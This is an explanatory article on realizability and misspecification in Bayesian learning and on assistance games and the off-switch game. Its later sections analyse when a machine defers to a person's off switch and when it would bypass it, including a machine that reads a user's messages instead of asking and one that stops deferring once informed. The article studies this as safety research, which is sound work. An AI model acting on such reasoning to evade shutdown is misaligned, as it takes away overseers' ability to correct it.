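# Realizability and correct-model assumptions in formal AI safety research

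## What it means for a model to contain the truth, and what happens when it does not

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is one of the possibilities a learner considers. Statisticians call a model that meets this assumption correctly specified, and learning theorists build many of their guarantees on it. In AI safety, the assumption appears in proofs about idealised machines. Researchers try to prove, for example, that a machine unsure of what a person wants will let the person switch it off, or that a machine in a certain position gains nothing by manipulating anyone. Many of these proofs start from a description of what a person could want, how people choose, or what causes what, and assume that the truth is somewhere in that description. If it isn't, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover the case, and finding out what the machine would do takes separate work.

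### A learner and its hypotheses

Most of the results concern Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of observations that could come in. "This coin lands heads 20% of the time, independently on each flip" is a hypothesis in this sense. "This coin is a bit odd" is not. The *prior* is the weight w(ν) that the learner gives each hypothesis ν before any data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. The *likelihood* of ν is the probability ν(x) that it gives to the data x that did arrive. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the weight after the data:

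w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

Here ξ(x), usually called the Bayes mixture, is the average of all the likelihoods, weighted by the prior. It keeps the weights adding up to 1 and is also the learner's overall forecast.

A learner that acts as well as observes also needs a policy and a reward function. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, and the learner looks for a policy with high average reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Each of its hypotheses now describes an environment by giving the probability of the next observation, given everything the learner has seen and done. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward under the mixture ξ.

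### Realizability, grain of truth, misspecification

The *hypothesis class* M is the set of hypotheses that the learner can represent and assign probability to. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis μ is in M. A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives μ a probability above zero. A model is *misspecified* when its class, likelihood or causal graph does not contain the truth. The economics paper *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes the same condition in people who learn from data but exclude the process that generates it.

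Researchers sometimes state the assumption explicitly. Marcus Hutter, whose work on general-purpose learning agents underlies much of the later theory, assumes in his 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that the true environment belongs to a known set.

A model class is realizable only if one of its members matches the truth exactly. If the truth is a slightly bent curve, a class of straight lines is not realizable, even if some line comes very close to the curve.

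If the class is finite or countable and every member has positive weight, realizability and a grain of truth are equivalent. They differ when the class is a continuum. Suppose a learner assumes a coin has some fixed bias and spreads its prior evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. If the true bias is 0.65, the truth is realizable because 0.65 is in the class, but the prior has no grain of truth because it assigns probability zero to exactly 0.65. This difference is mostly harmless for predicting the next flip, but it changes which theorems apply.

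The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used it in 1993 for players who learn about each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) separates a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger one, the player's true environment, which consists of the game and the other players' strategies, is in the class with positive weight. In the weaker one, the player only has to give positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. Both versions also require a player's own best strategy to be in the class that players use to model each other, which is hard to arrange. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small case where it works. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each thinks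 the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and then defect for good. The best reply to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the class is consistent. Adding tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, breaks this consistency because the best reply is then no longer in the class.

No learner can include every possibility, so its designer has to choose what to leave out. For any forecaster, there is a sequence that defeats it. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the standard construction, which goes back to Shane Legg. At each step, the next symbol is whichever of two the forecaster assigns the lower probability. The sequence is deterministic, so somebody who knew the rule could predict every symbol correctly, but the forecaster gets every one wrong.

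### Identifiability, good priors and agnostic learning

*Identifiability* is the separate question of whether unlimited data would single out the truth, given that the truth is in the class. A reader's comment under the blog post *Understanding the merging of opinions* gives an example where it would not. Charlie flips a coin repeatedly and reports results to Alice and Bob, who consider three hypotheses: the coin is fair and Charlie reports every flip; the coin always lands heads; or the coin is fair but Charlie reports only the heads. Alice's prior is 40%, 40% and 20%, and Bob's is 40%, 20% and 40%. Charlie reports only heads. The first hypothesis soon becomes very improbable, but the other two assign the same probability to every report, so their relative odds never change. Alice ends up at two to one for the always-heads coin and Bob at two to one against. If one of those two hypotheses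 is true, both learners have a grain of truth, yet one of them will always give the false hypothesis about two-thirds probability, even while forecasting the reports perfectly. A machine that learns what people want from what they do could easily be in the same position.

Realizability also doesn't guarantee a good prior, though a bad one does surprisingly little harm to pure prediction. Leike's thesis bounds the number of mistakes when the truth is deterministic. Each time the symbol the learner rated most likely turns out wrong, the mixture had given the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it has assigned to the whole true sequence falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below the truth's prior weight, so a weight of one in a million allows at most 19 mistakes in total.

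A learner that acts, rather than only predicts, can fail to learn the truth even when its prior contains it. Suppose a learner believes that a door leads either to a large reward or to a pit with no way out. If its prior puts 99% on the pit and the reward is not enormous, the Bayes-optimal policy is to leave the door shut. The learner then never gets evidence about the door, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 even if the reward is real. Leike and colleagues show more generally that where one wrong action can permanently reduce future reward, a Bayes-optimal agent with a grain of truth may never explore enough to overcome the bias of its prior. They also show that Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it for a while, does learn to act optimally in the long run. But this guarantee doesn't rule out falling into a pit, because it compares the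 agent with the best policy from its current position, and at the bottom of a pit every policy is equally good.

*Agnostic learning* drops realizability and asks for less. The term comes from Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, who explain in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992) that the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation. The learner then only has to do about as well as the best member of its class. Lecture notes from UMass give the usual definition. Write R(h) for the risk of a hypothesis h, its expected loss on a fresh example. A class H is agnostically learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples after which the algorithm returns some ĥ with

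R(ĥ) ≤ min R(h) + ε

except with probability δ, where the minimum runs over the class, and this has to hold whatever distribution the examples come from. Under realizability the minimum is zero and the definition turns into the ordinary one.

Much of machine learning relies on this guarantee, but it is relative to the class. The term ε measures the distance from the best answer available in the class, not from the right answer, so if the best member is bad, a learner that matches it is bad too. The guarantee also depends on the choice of loss. The best hypothesis for forecasting may not be the best one for acting, as the first coin example below shows.

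### What realizability buys

The main benefit of a grain of truth comes from the merging of opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let P be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and Q the learner's mixture. Suppose that P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q, meaning that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Then, with P-probability 1, the learner's conditional forecasts converge to the true ones as data accumulate. They converge in total variation, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event, including events about the entire infinite future. A grain of truth guarantees absolute continuity because a mixture that contains P with positive weight w gives every event at least w times its true probability.

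QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, one of a series of open lectures on computational economics, goes through the proof. Let Zₙ be the true probability of the first n observations divided by the probability the learner assigns them. Under the learner's probabilities, Zₙ is a martingale, so its expected next value always equals its present value. Martingales of this kind converge, and when the data come from the true distribution P, the limit is above zero. If the learner's predictions still differed from the true probabilities, new data would keep changing the ratio, so the two must agree once the ratio has stopped changing.

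The condition is also close to necessary. Leike's thesis cites a converse by Kalai and Lehrer, by which absolute continuity must hold if the learner gives positive probability to every finite stretch of data that could occur and its forecasts merge with the truth in this strong sense. Absolute continuity can fail even in simple cases. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin has bias 2/3 and Bob is certain that it is fair. Their forecasts never get closer, however long they watch the coin together, because by the law of large numbers each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other is sure of.

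A prior over a continuum of hypotheses is an intermediate case, because it can cover the truth without giving it positive probability. QuantEcon simulates two learners with opposite priors over the bias of a coin, one starting with a forecast of 0.11 for heads and the other with 0.89, and gives them a coin of bias 0.65. Neither has a grain of truth, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover the case. Their forecasts still converge for other reasons, but much faster for the next flip than for the whole future. After 600 flips, they differ by about one percentage point on the next flip, while the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. Leike's thesis notes that Laplace's rule, the forecast that results from an even prior over biases, merges with every fixed-bias coin in a weaker sense that covers only the next few observations, and that no forecaster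 can merge with all such coins in the strong sense. For most purposes, only the next few observations matter.

A more important limit applies to a learner that acts. Its observations depend on its policy, so the theorem covers only the sequences that policy produces. The thesis shows what this implies for rewards. When a learner follows a fixed policy and its forecasts merge, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The same need not hold for policies the learner never tries. If it wrongly rates a much better policy as worse, it won't follow that policy and won't discover the mistake. In the earlier example, the door stays shut, and every forecast about the learner's side of it comes true. Economists call this kind of stable state a self-confirming equilibrium.

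### What a Bayesian does without it

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. The weights always add up to 1, so if every hypothesis in the class predicts badly, the weight goes to the least bad one. A learner that looks only at its posterior can then become extremely confident without any sign that all its hypotheses are poor. Its own expectations don't help it detect the problem either. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) points out that a Bayesian's beliefs converge with probability 1 according to its own prior, but that this guarantees nothing about the real world if the prior leaves it out.

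Which hypothesis counts as least bad? The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average amount, per observation, by which the log-probability that Q gives to the data falls short of what P gives. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P. Suppose observations come independently from P and the learner compares Q₁ with Q₂. Each observation adds ln(Q₁(x)/Q₂(x)) to the logarithm of the odds between them, and the average addition is D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁). Any gap in divergence, however slight, accumulates in proportion to the number of observations, so the odds grow exponentially in favour of the nearer hypothesis.

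Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the founding result, that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, and that may have more than one member. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to very large classes and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that some hypothesis P* in the class is at finite divergence from it. They show that the posterior weight outside a shrinking neighbourhood of P* goes to zero under two main conditions. The prior must put enough weight very close to P*, and the class must not be too complex, measured by how many convex sets of a certain kind are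 needed to cover it.

The nearest hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a regression curve assuming normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors are not normal. The model is wrong about the error distribution, which the user wasn't asking about. Whether a misspecification does harm depends on whether the nearest hypothesis is right about the things that affect the learner's decisions.

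### A coin outside the class

A coin lands heads 40% of the time. The learner considers only two hypotheses, 20% and 60%, and starts with even odds between them. In percentage points both are equally far off. In divergence they are not:

- for 20%: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.105 nats
- for 60%: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081 nats

So 60% is nearer, by about 0.024 nats a flip. Every head multiplies the odds for 60% over 20% by 3, since 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every tail halves them. After 1,000 flips with the expected 400 heads, the odds are 3⁴⁰⁰/2⁶⁰⁰, or about 17 billion to one for 60%. Luck still matters a good deal, because one more head in place of a tail changes the odds sixfold. The odds favour 20% in about one run in five after 1,000 flips, and in fewer than one in two hundred after 10,000.

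Now somebody offers bets on the coin at even odds. The learner is sure that heads comes up 60% of the time, so it bets on heads and expects to gain 0.2 per unit staked. Instead, it loses 0.2 per unit on average. Tails come up more often than heads, but each tail only halves the learner's odds for the 60% hypothesis, while each head triples them, so over a long run the learner grows surer of that hypothesis even as it loses money. The hypothesis it rejected describes the coin less well, but acting on it would have led the learner to bet on tails and gain 0.2 per unit on average.

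The example works for any true rate between about 38.7% and 50%, where 60% is the nearer of the two hypotheses but tails is the better bet. An agnostic learner that scored each hypothesis by the winnings it leads to would settle on 20% and do well. The Bayesian uses Bayes' rule, which scores hypotheses by log-probability regardless of the winnings.

Even a small grain of truth would have fixed all this. If the class had included the 40% hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, that hypothesis would have gained about 0.081 nats per flip on its nearest rival and should have overtaken it after roughly 160 flips.

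### Posteriors that miss the nearest hypothesis, or never settle

In the coin example, the learner converged to the hypothesis the theory predicts, but this does not always happen. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the posterior does not concentrate at the nearest hypothesis, even though the prior meets the usual support condition of giving weight to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of that hypothesis.

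Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that Bayesian inference can fail even in a setting as ordinary as linear regression. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads they drew X uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1 and set Y to noise around zero. On tails they set both X and Y to zero. The learner chose among polynomials of various degrees and assumed, falsely, that the noise was equally strong everywhere. The hypothesis nearest the truth was the simplest one, a flat line at zero. It had substantial prior weight and made the best predictions of any in the class, and about half of the points lay exactly on it. Yet as data came in, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which fit the noise and predicted badly. When the noise was equal everywhere, the same method worked very well.

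The failure occurs because Bayesian updating favors higher log-scores, and a blend of bad hypotheses can score better than the best single hypothesis by taking shapes that no member of the class has. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which slows the updating. In one illustration, their method chose a power of about 0.4 and the predictions recovered. They say that how often the failure arises with real data needs further study. When the class was a single large model of fixed size, ordinary Bayesian updating did eventually find the best approximation, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. Still, a designer who accepts that the model is wrong cannot count on getting the best approximation to the truth.

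In other cases the learner's beliefs never settle. For example, a learner might observe a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds is a random walk, and the learner swings forever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. Berk had already shown that beliefs need not converge in such situations.

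A second coin example uses deterministic sequences. After h heads in N flips, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a probability of (h+1)/(N+2) of landing heads. This is the prediction of a Bayesian who assumes the coin has a fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over all biases. The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to two sequences that no fixed bias produces. In the first, heads and tails alternate, and the forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast any fixed bias can give. The second comes in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on.

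After the first block, the rule gives heads a probability of (1+1)/(1+2) = 2/3, and two tails follow. It then gives tails (2+1)/(3+2) = 3/5, and four heads follow. With 5 heads in 7 flips, it gives heads 6/9 = 2/3, and eight tails follow. The probability of heads is exactly 2/3 after every block of heads, and the probability of tails after successive blocks of tails is 3/5, 11/17, 43/65, and so on, approaching 2/3. The learner therefore ends every block giving about 2/3 to the outcome that does not occur in the next block. It needs about a third of the next block to return to even odds, and because the blocks double in length, each period in which it favors the wrong outcome lasts about twice as long as the one before.

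Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem does not apply here because the flips are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The running frequency of heads swings between a third and two thirds and has no limit, so the nearest fixed bias keeps moving, and the learner's estimate always lags behind it. The outcome the learner rates more likely does come up about two flips in three, which is better than guessing. But the learner will never learn the rule that generates the sequence, however much data it sees, even though the rule can be stated in one line.

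When a learner acts on its model, its actions can change which model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor's model ignores regression to the mean and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. An honest instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest. The next performance then falls by about 0.8 on average after praise and rises by about 0.8 after criticism, so in the best-fitting model the effect of criticism is about 1.6 higher than the effect of praise. If the penalty for lying is not too large, the instructor begins to criticise some good performances as well. That changes which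 performances come before praise and which come before criticism, so the best-fitting effects change too.

Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a resting point where the policy is optimal given the belief, and the belief is the nearest, in divergence, to the data that policy generates. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such a point. But it doesn't have to converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) treats cases where the actions never settle, though their long-run frequencies may. So for a machine that learns while it acts, the nearest hypothesis is often not well defined until we specify what the machine does.

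### Whose model is it?

Three objects do the work of the hypothesis class in the safety theorems, and they don't all belong to the same party.

The first is the reward class, the set of reward functions in the machine's model among which it looks for the person's. That function is the central unknown in assistance games, where a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. Each value of a reward parameter, θ, identifies one function in the class, and realizability means that some value of θ identifies the person's actual reward function.

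The machine also has a model of the human, which describes how a person's actions depend on their reward function. This model serves as the likelihood, and without it an observed choice would be no evidence about θ. Each of the machine's hypotheses is therefore a pair, a reward function and a way of choosing. Even when the class contains the person's reward function, the pair can be wrong because people don't choose the way the human model describes. The posterior then concentrates on whichever θ best compensates for the error in the human model, and, as with the coin, more data only makes the machine more confident in that θ.

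The causal graph is the researcher's model of a machine and its surroundings, and the machine need not contain anything like it. The researcher uses the arrows to work out which variables the machine would have a reason to influence. If an arrow is missing, the researcher reaches a valid conclusion about a different system. The graph is not learned from data, so no posterior drifts towards a nearest hypothesis, and the mistake stays hidden unless someone checks the graph, even though the machine's own beliefs may be accurate.

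## Assistance games and the assumptions behind their theorems

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the assistance game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine with its user. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers which reward function the behaviour would maximise. It identifies two flaws in this approach. First, a machine that watches a person fetch coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the machine watches teaches it very little about making coffee. In an assistance game, the machine tries to maximise the person's reward from the start, without yet knowing what that reward is, and the person takes into account that the machine is learning.

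### The definition

The game consists of

- a set S of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which give the chance of each next state after the person does aᴴ and the machine does aᴿ;
- a reward class, made up of a set Θ of reward parameters and a function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that fixes the reward for each of them;
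- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Before play begins, s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the machine know P₀. In each round, they observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected total reward.

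A small example from the 2016 paper shows why the person would teach the machine. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.49, a person who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine would infer that θ is below one half, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but a machine that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

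The definition requires more of the prior than realizability does, because the machine's prior must be the actual distribution from which θ is drawn. The solution is therefore optimal on average over the people P₀ describes, but it may serve someone with an unusual θ badly. The class of possible reward functions is also fixed. In the stationery example, no θ describes a person who needs paperclips and staples in pairs, or who has no use for more than ten of either.

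### From a game to a decision problem

Cooperative games with hidden information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this game reduces to a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the full state of the world. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states.

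The reduction introduces a coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The person then takes the action assigned to their own θ. The hidden states are the pairs (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| of them. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. When the person acts, the coordinator rules out every θ for which the rule prescribes a different action. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

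The coordinator has a great many rules to choose from, though. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use a cooking game in which each player adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, and the machine doesn't know whether the person wants a sandwich or soup. Two recipes allow 4² = 16 rules for the person, and combining these with the machine's four actions gives 64 options per round. Ten recipes would give over four million. Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. Once the planner has fixed how the machine will respond later, it can calculate what a person with each θ would do now.

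The coordinator also makes the human model correct by construction, because it sets the rule that links the person's actions to θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this amounts to programming both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". Malik and colleagues add that the machine's policy is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. Their own method allows the person to make mistakes and needs only a known formula for the probability of each action, given the total reward the person can expect after it. In the usual formula, that probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected total reward and a higher β means a more reliable person.

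The requirement still applies in much larger games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents an assistant for the building game Minecraft, where the user could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The paper identifies accurate modelling of users' behaviour as one of the two things that make such games hard. The assistant relies on a neural network that predicts what the person will do.

### The off-switch game

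The best-known theorems about assistance games concern a game with a single round. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action a, which is worth Uₐ to the person. The person knows Uₐ, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can carry out a at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose a and wait, and the person then either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

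| Machine's move | Person would switch it off | Person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a and wait | 0 | Uₐ |
| Do a at once | Uₐ | Uₐ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(Uₐ) be the probability that the person lets the machine go ahead. The machine's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(Uₐ) · Uₐ] − max{E[Uₐ], 0}

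Waiting can be worth more than both acting and stopping only if the person's choice depends on Uₐ. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would be worth a fixed fraction of E[Uₐ], which can never exceed the value of the better of the other two options.

Theorem 1 assumes a rational person, who lets the machine go ahead exactly when Uₐ ≥ 0. Waiting then yields Uₐ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(Uₐ, 0)]. Since max(Uₐ, 0) is always at least Uₐ and at least 0, its expected value is at least E[Uₐ] and at least 0, so Δ ≥ 0.

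The proof also shows how large the incentive is. The expected gain from good actions that the person lets through is G = E[max(Uₐ, 0)], and the expected loss from bad actions that the person stops is L = E[max(−Uₐ, 0)]. Since E[Uₐ] = G − L, waiting beats acting by L and beats stopping by G, and Δ is the smaller of the two. Δ is positive if the machine assigns some probability to action a being harmful and some to it being beneficial.

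In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in which Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking's value to Alice is uniformly distributed from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain from asking, Δ, is therefore 18 − 10 = 8. This equals L, the 40% chance that Alice would dislike the hotel times an average loss of 20. If Rob's belief instead ranges from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but Δ is only 0.5.

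Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good's 1967 version of that theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, can learn without losing utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. On average, such an agent does at least as well if it learns before it chooses. Here the information is Alice's yes or no. But Neth points out that deferring differs slightly from learning, because a machine that defers can't hear the answer and then ignore it. This restriction does no harm if Alice's answers are always right.

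Asking Alice does have a downside if she is sometimes wrong. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Asking her and following her answer is then worth (1 − ε)G − εL, while booking outright is still worth G − L, so Rob asks only if ε is below L/(G + L). This limit is 8/26, or about 31%, in the first version of the example, and 0.5/41 in the second, which gives Neth's figure of about 1.2%. If Alice's error rate were 2% in the second version, Rob would lose nothing by listening to her, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

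### A person who makes mistakes

People are more likely to get a decision wrong when little depends on it. The off-switch paper models this with a *noisily rational* person, who lets the machine go ahead with probability

π(Uₐ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Uₐ/β))

Here β = 0 means a rational person, and a very large β means someone who might as well toss a coin. (The β of Malik and colleagues runs the other way.) Theorem 2 assumes that the machine's belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

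Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

where π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with Uₐ, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, that means pressing the switch, and if μ is negative, it means letting the machine go ahead.

The proof uses a standard identity for a normal variable X: E[X f(X)] = μE[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)]. Setting f = π gives the value of waiting as μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, turns the first term into −|μ|Pr(C), the machine's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The second term, σ²E[π′], is its expected gain because the person does not choose at random. This gain is large when the machine is very uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on Uₐ.

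Suppose Rob has a normal belief with the same mean and spread as in the first hotel example, so that μ = 10 and σ is about 29. If Alice is rational, the gain is about 10.8 and the loss 3.6, so Δ is 7.2. At β = 20, where she would approve a booking worth −20 to her about 27% of the time, Δ is about 3. Near β = 42, Δ reaches zero, and beyond that Rob books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do, and the toddler's choices carry almost no information, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

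In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the normal distribution and the formula for errors. They show that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the machine's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is (G), the average loss if it isn't (L), and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when L times the chance of a correct refusal exceeds G times the chance of a mistaken one.

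Making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants gives it more reason to defer but makes it less useful. The off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues includes a calculation in which a machine gets a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. In this calculation, the customer does best when the machine's uncertainty equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Requiring a given incentive to defer reduces the machine's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

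### Where the proofs need a correct model

The machine computes Δ from its own beliefs, so the theorems describe what it will do even if those beliefs are false. The truth still affects whether the machine ends up with the kind of belief the theorems require, and whether the person is better off when the machine defers.

Theorem 1 requires only that the machine's prior give some probability to values of Uₐ on both sides of zero, so the prior can otherwise be badly wrong. If the person is rational, waiting gives them the better of Uₐ and 0 whatever the machine believed. But in a longer game, the machine's belief about Uₐ comes from its reward class Θ and the evidence so far. If the action is good under every reward function in Θ that fits the evidence, then L is zero, the machine gains nothing by waiting, and the slightest chance of a mistaken refusal is enough to make it act. The action may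 still be a disaster under the person's real reward function if that function isn't in Θ. Ryan Carey later built counterexamples for this situation.

Both proofs also replace the person with the function π in their first step. If the real person doesn't follow π, the Δ that the machine calculates doesn't apply to them. The machine will wait for the toddler's decision if it overestimates people's judgement, and override a competent adult if it underestimates it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game as a game of signals between a sender and a receiver, and also assumes that all its parameters are common knowledge between them.

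Using the function π also assumes that the person can tell what the action is worth, which is a strong assumption if the machine knows things the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the two players different information and find that limited communication can make a machine defer less under optimal play, even though it never lowers their expected shared payoff. A Berkeley dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, extends assistance games in general to players who see only part of the physical world.

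The last assumption, in the term max{E[Uₐ], 0}, is that the machine must either ask or act on what it already believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because a machine that could learn about the person's preferences elsewhere might disable its off switch, collect the information and then decide. Suppose that Rob can read Alice's messages and find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her. Reading them is worth 18, as much as asking a perfectly reliable Alice. If she answers wrongly 1% of the time, asking is worth only 17.74, so Rob reads the messages and doesn't ask. Cases like this one are the basis for the argument that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can.

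The authors left the effects of misspecification and games of more than one round to future work. Russell's slides for a talk, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), present the result more strongly, as a theorem that the robot is "provably beneficial". They also describe the person as acting "roughly according to θ". The theorem holds inside the model, and how closely the person must act according to θ depends on σ, μ and β.

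### Two theorems from July 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference θₜ from a finite set and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance, so it can't depend on what the assistant does.

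The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that maps preferences to the person's actions and another that maps those actions to the assistant's responses. This benchmark can be modest. A person with two buttons and twenty preferences can't tell the assistant much under any policy. For a fraction α, the *assistance regret* is

α · (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward obtained)

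The paper gives efficient algorithms whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee the players an average that approaches at least 0.57. If the players agree on a code before the game, the regret grows as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve a better fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

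The proof treats the assistant's policy as a list that pairs each human action with a response. A person with a given preference picks the best pair on the list. Adding a pair never makes the list worse, but each new pair helps less as the list grows, and known algorithms for problems with this kind of diminishing returns reach 1 − 1/e of the optimum. The person runs an algorithm of this kind that rarely changes policy, while the assistant runs one that adapts quickly when the person does change.

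In the version without a shared code, the assistant needs no prior over preferences and no human model, only its list of actions and the rewards it receives, so it could hardly be misspecified in the sense that matters for the off-switch game. The theorem instead assumes that the assistant observes the person's true reward after every round, which the machine in the off-switch game never does before it has to choose. It also assumes that the person knows how every pair of actions would score under every preference and runs the prescribed algorithm, whereas the older theorems require the machine to predict the person correctly.

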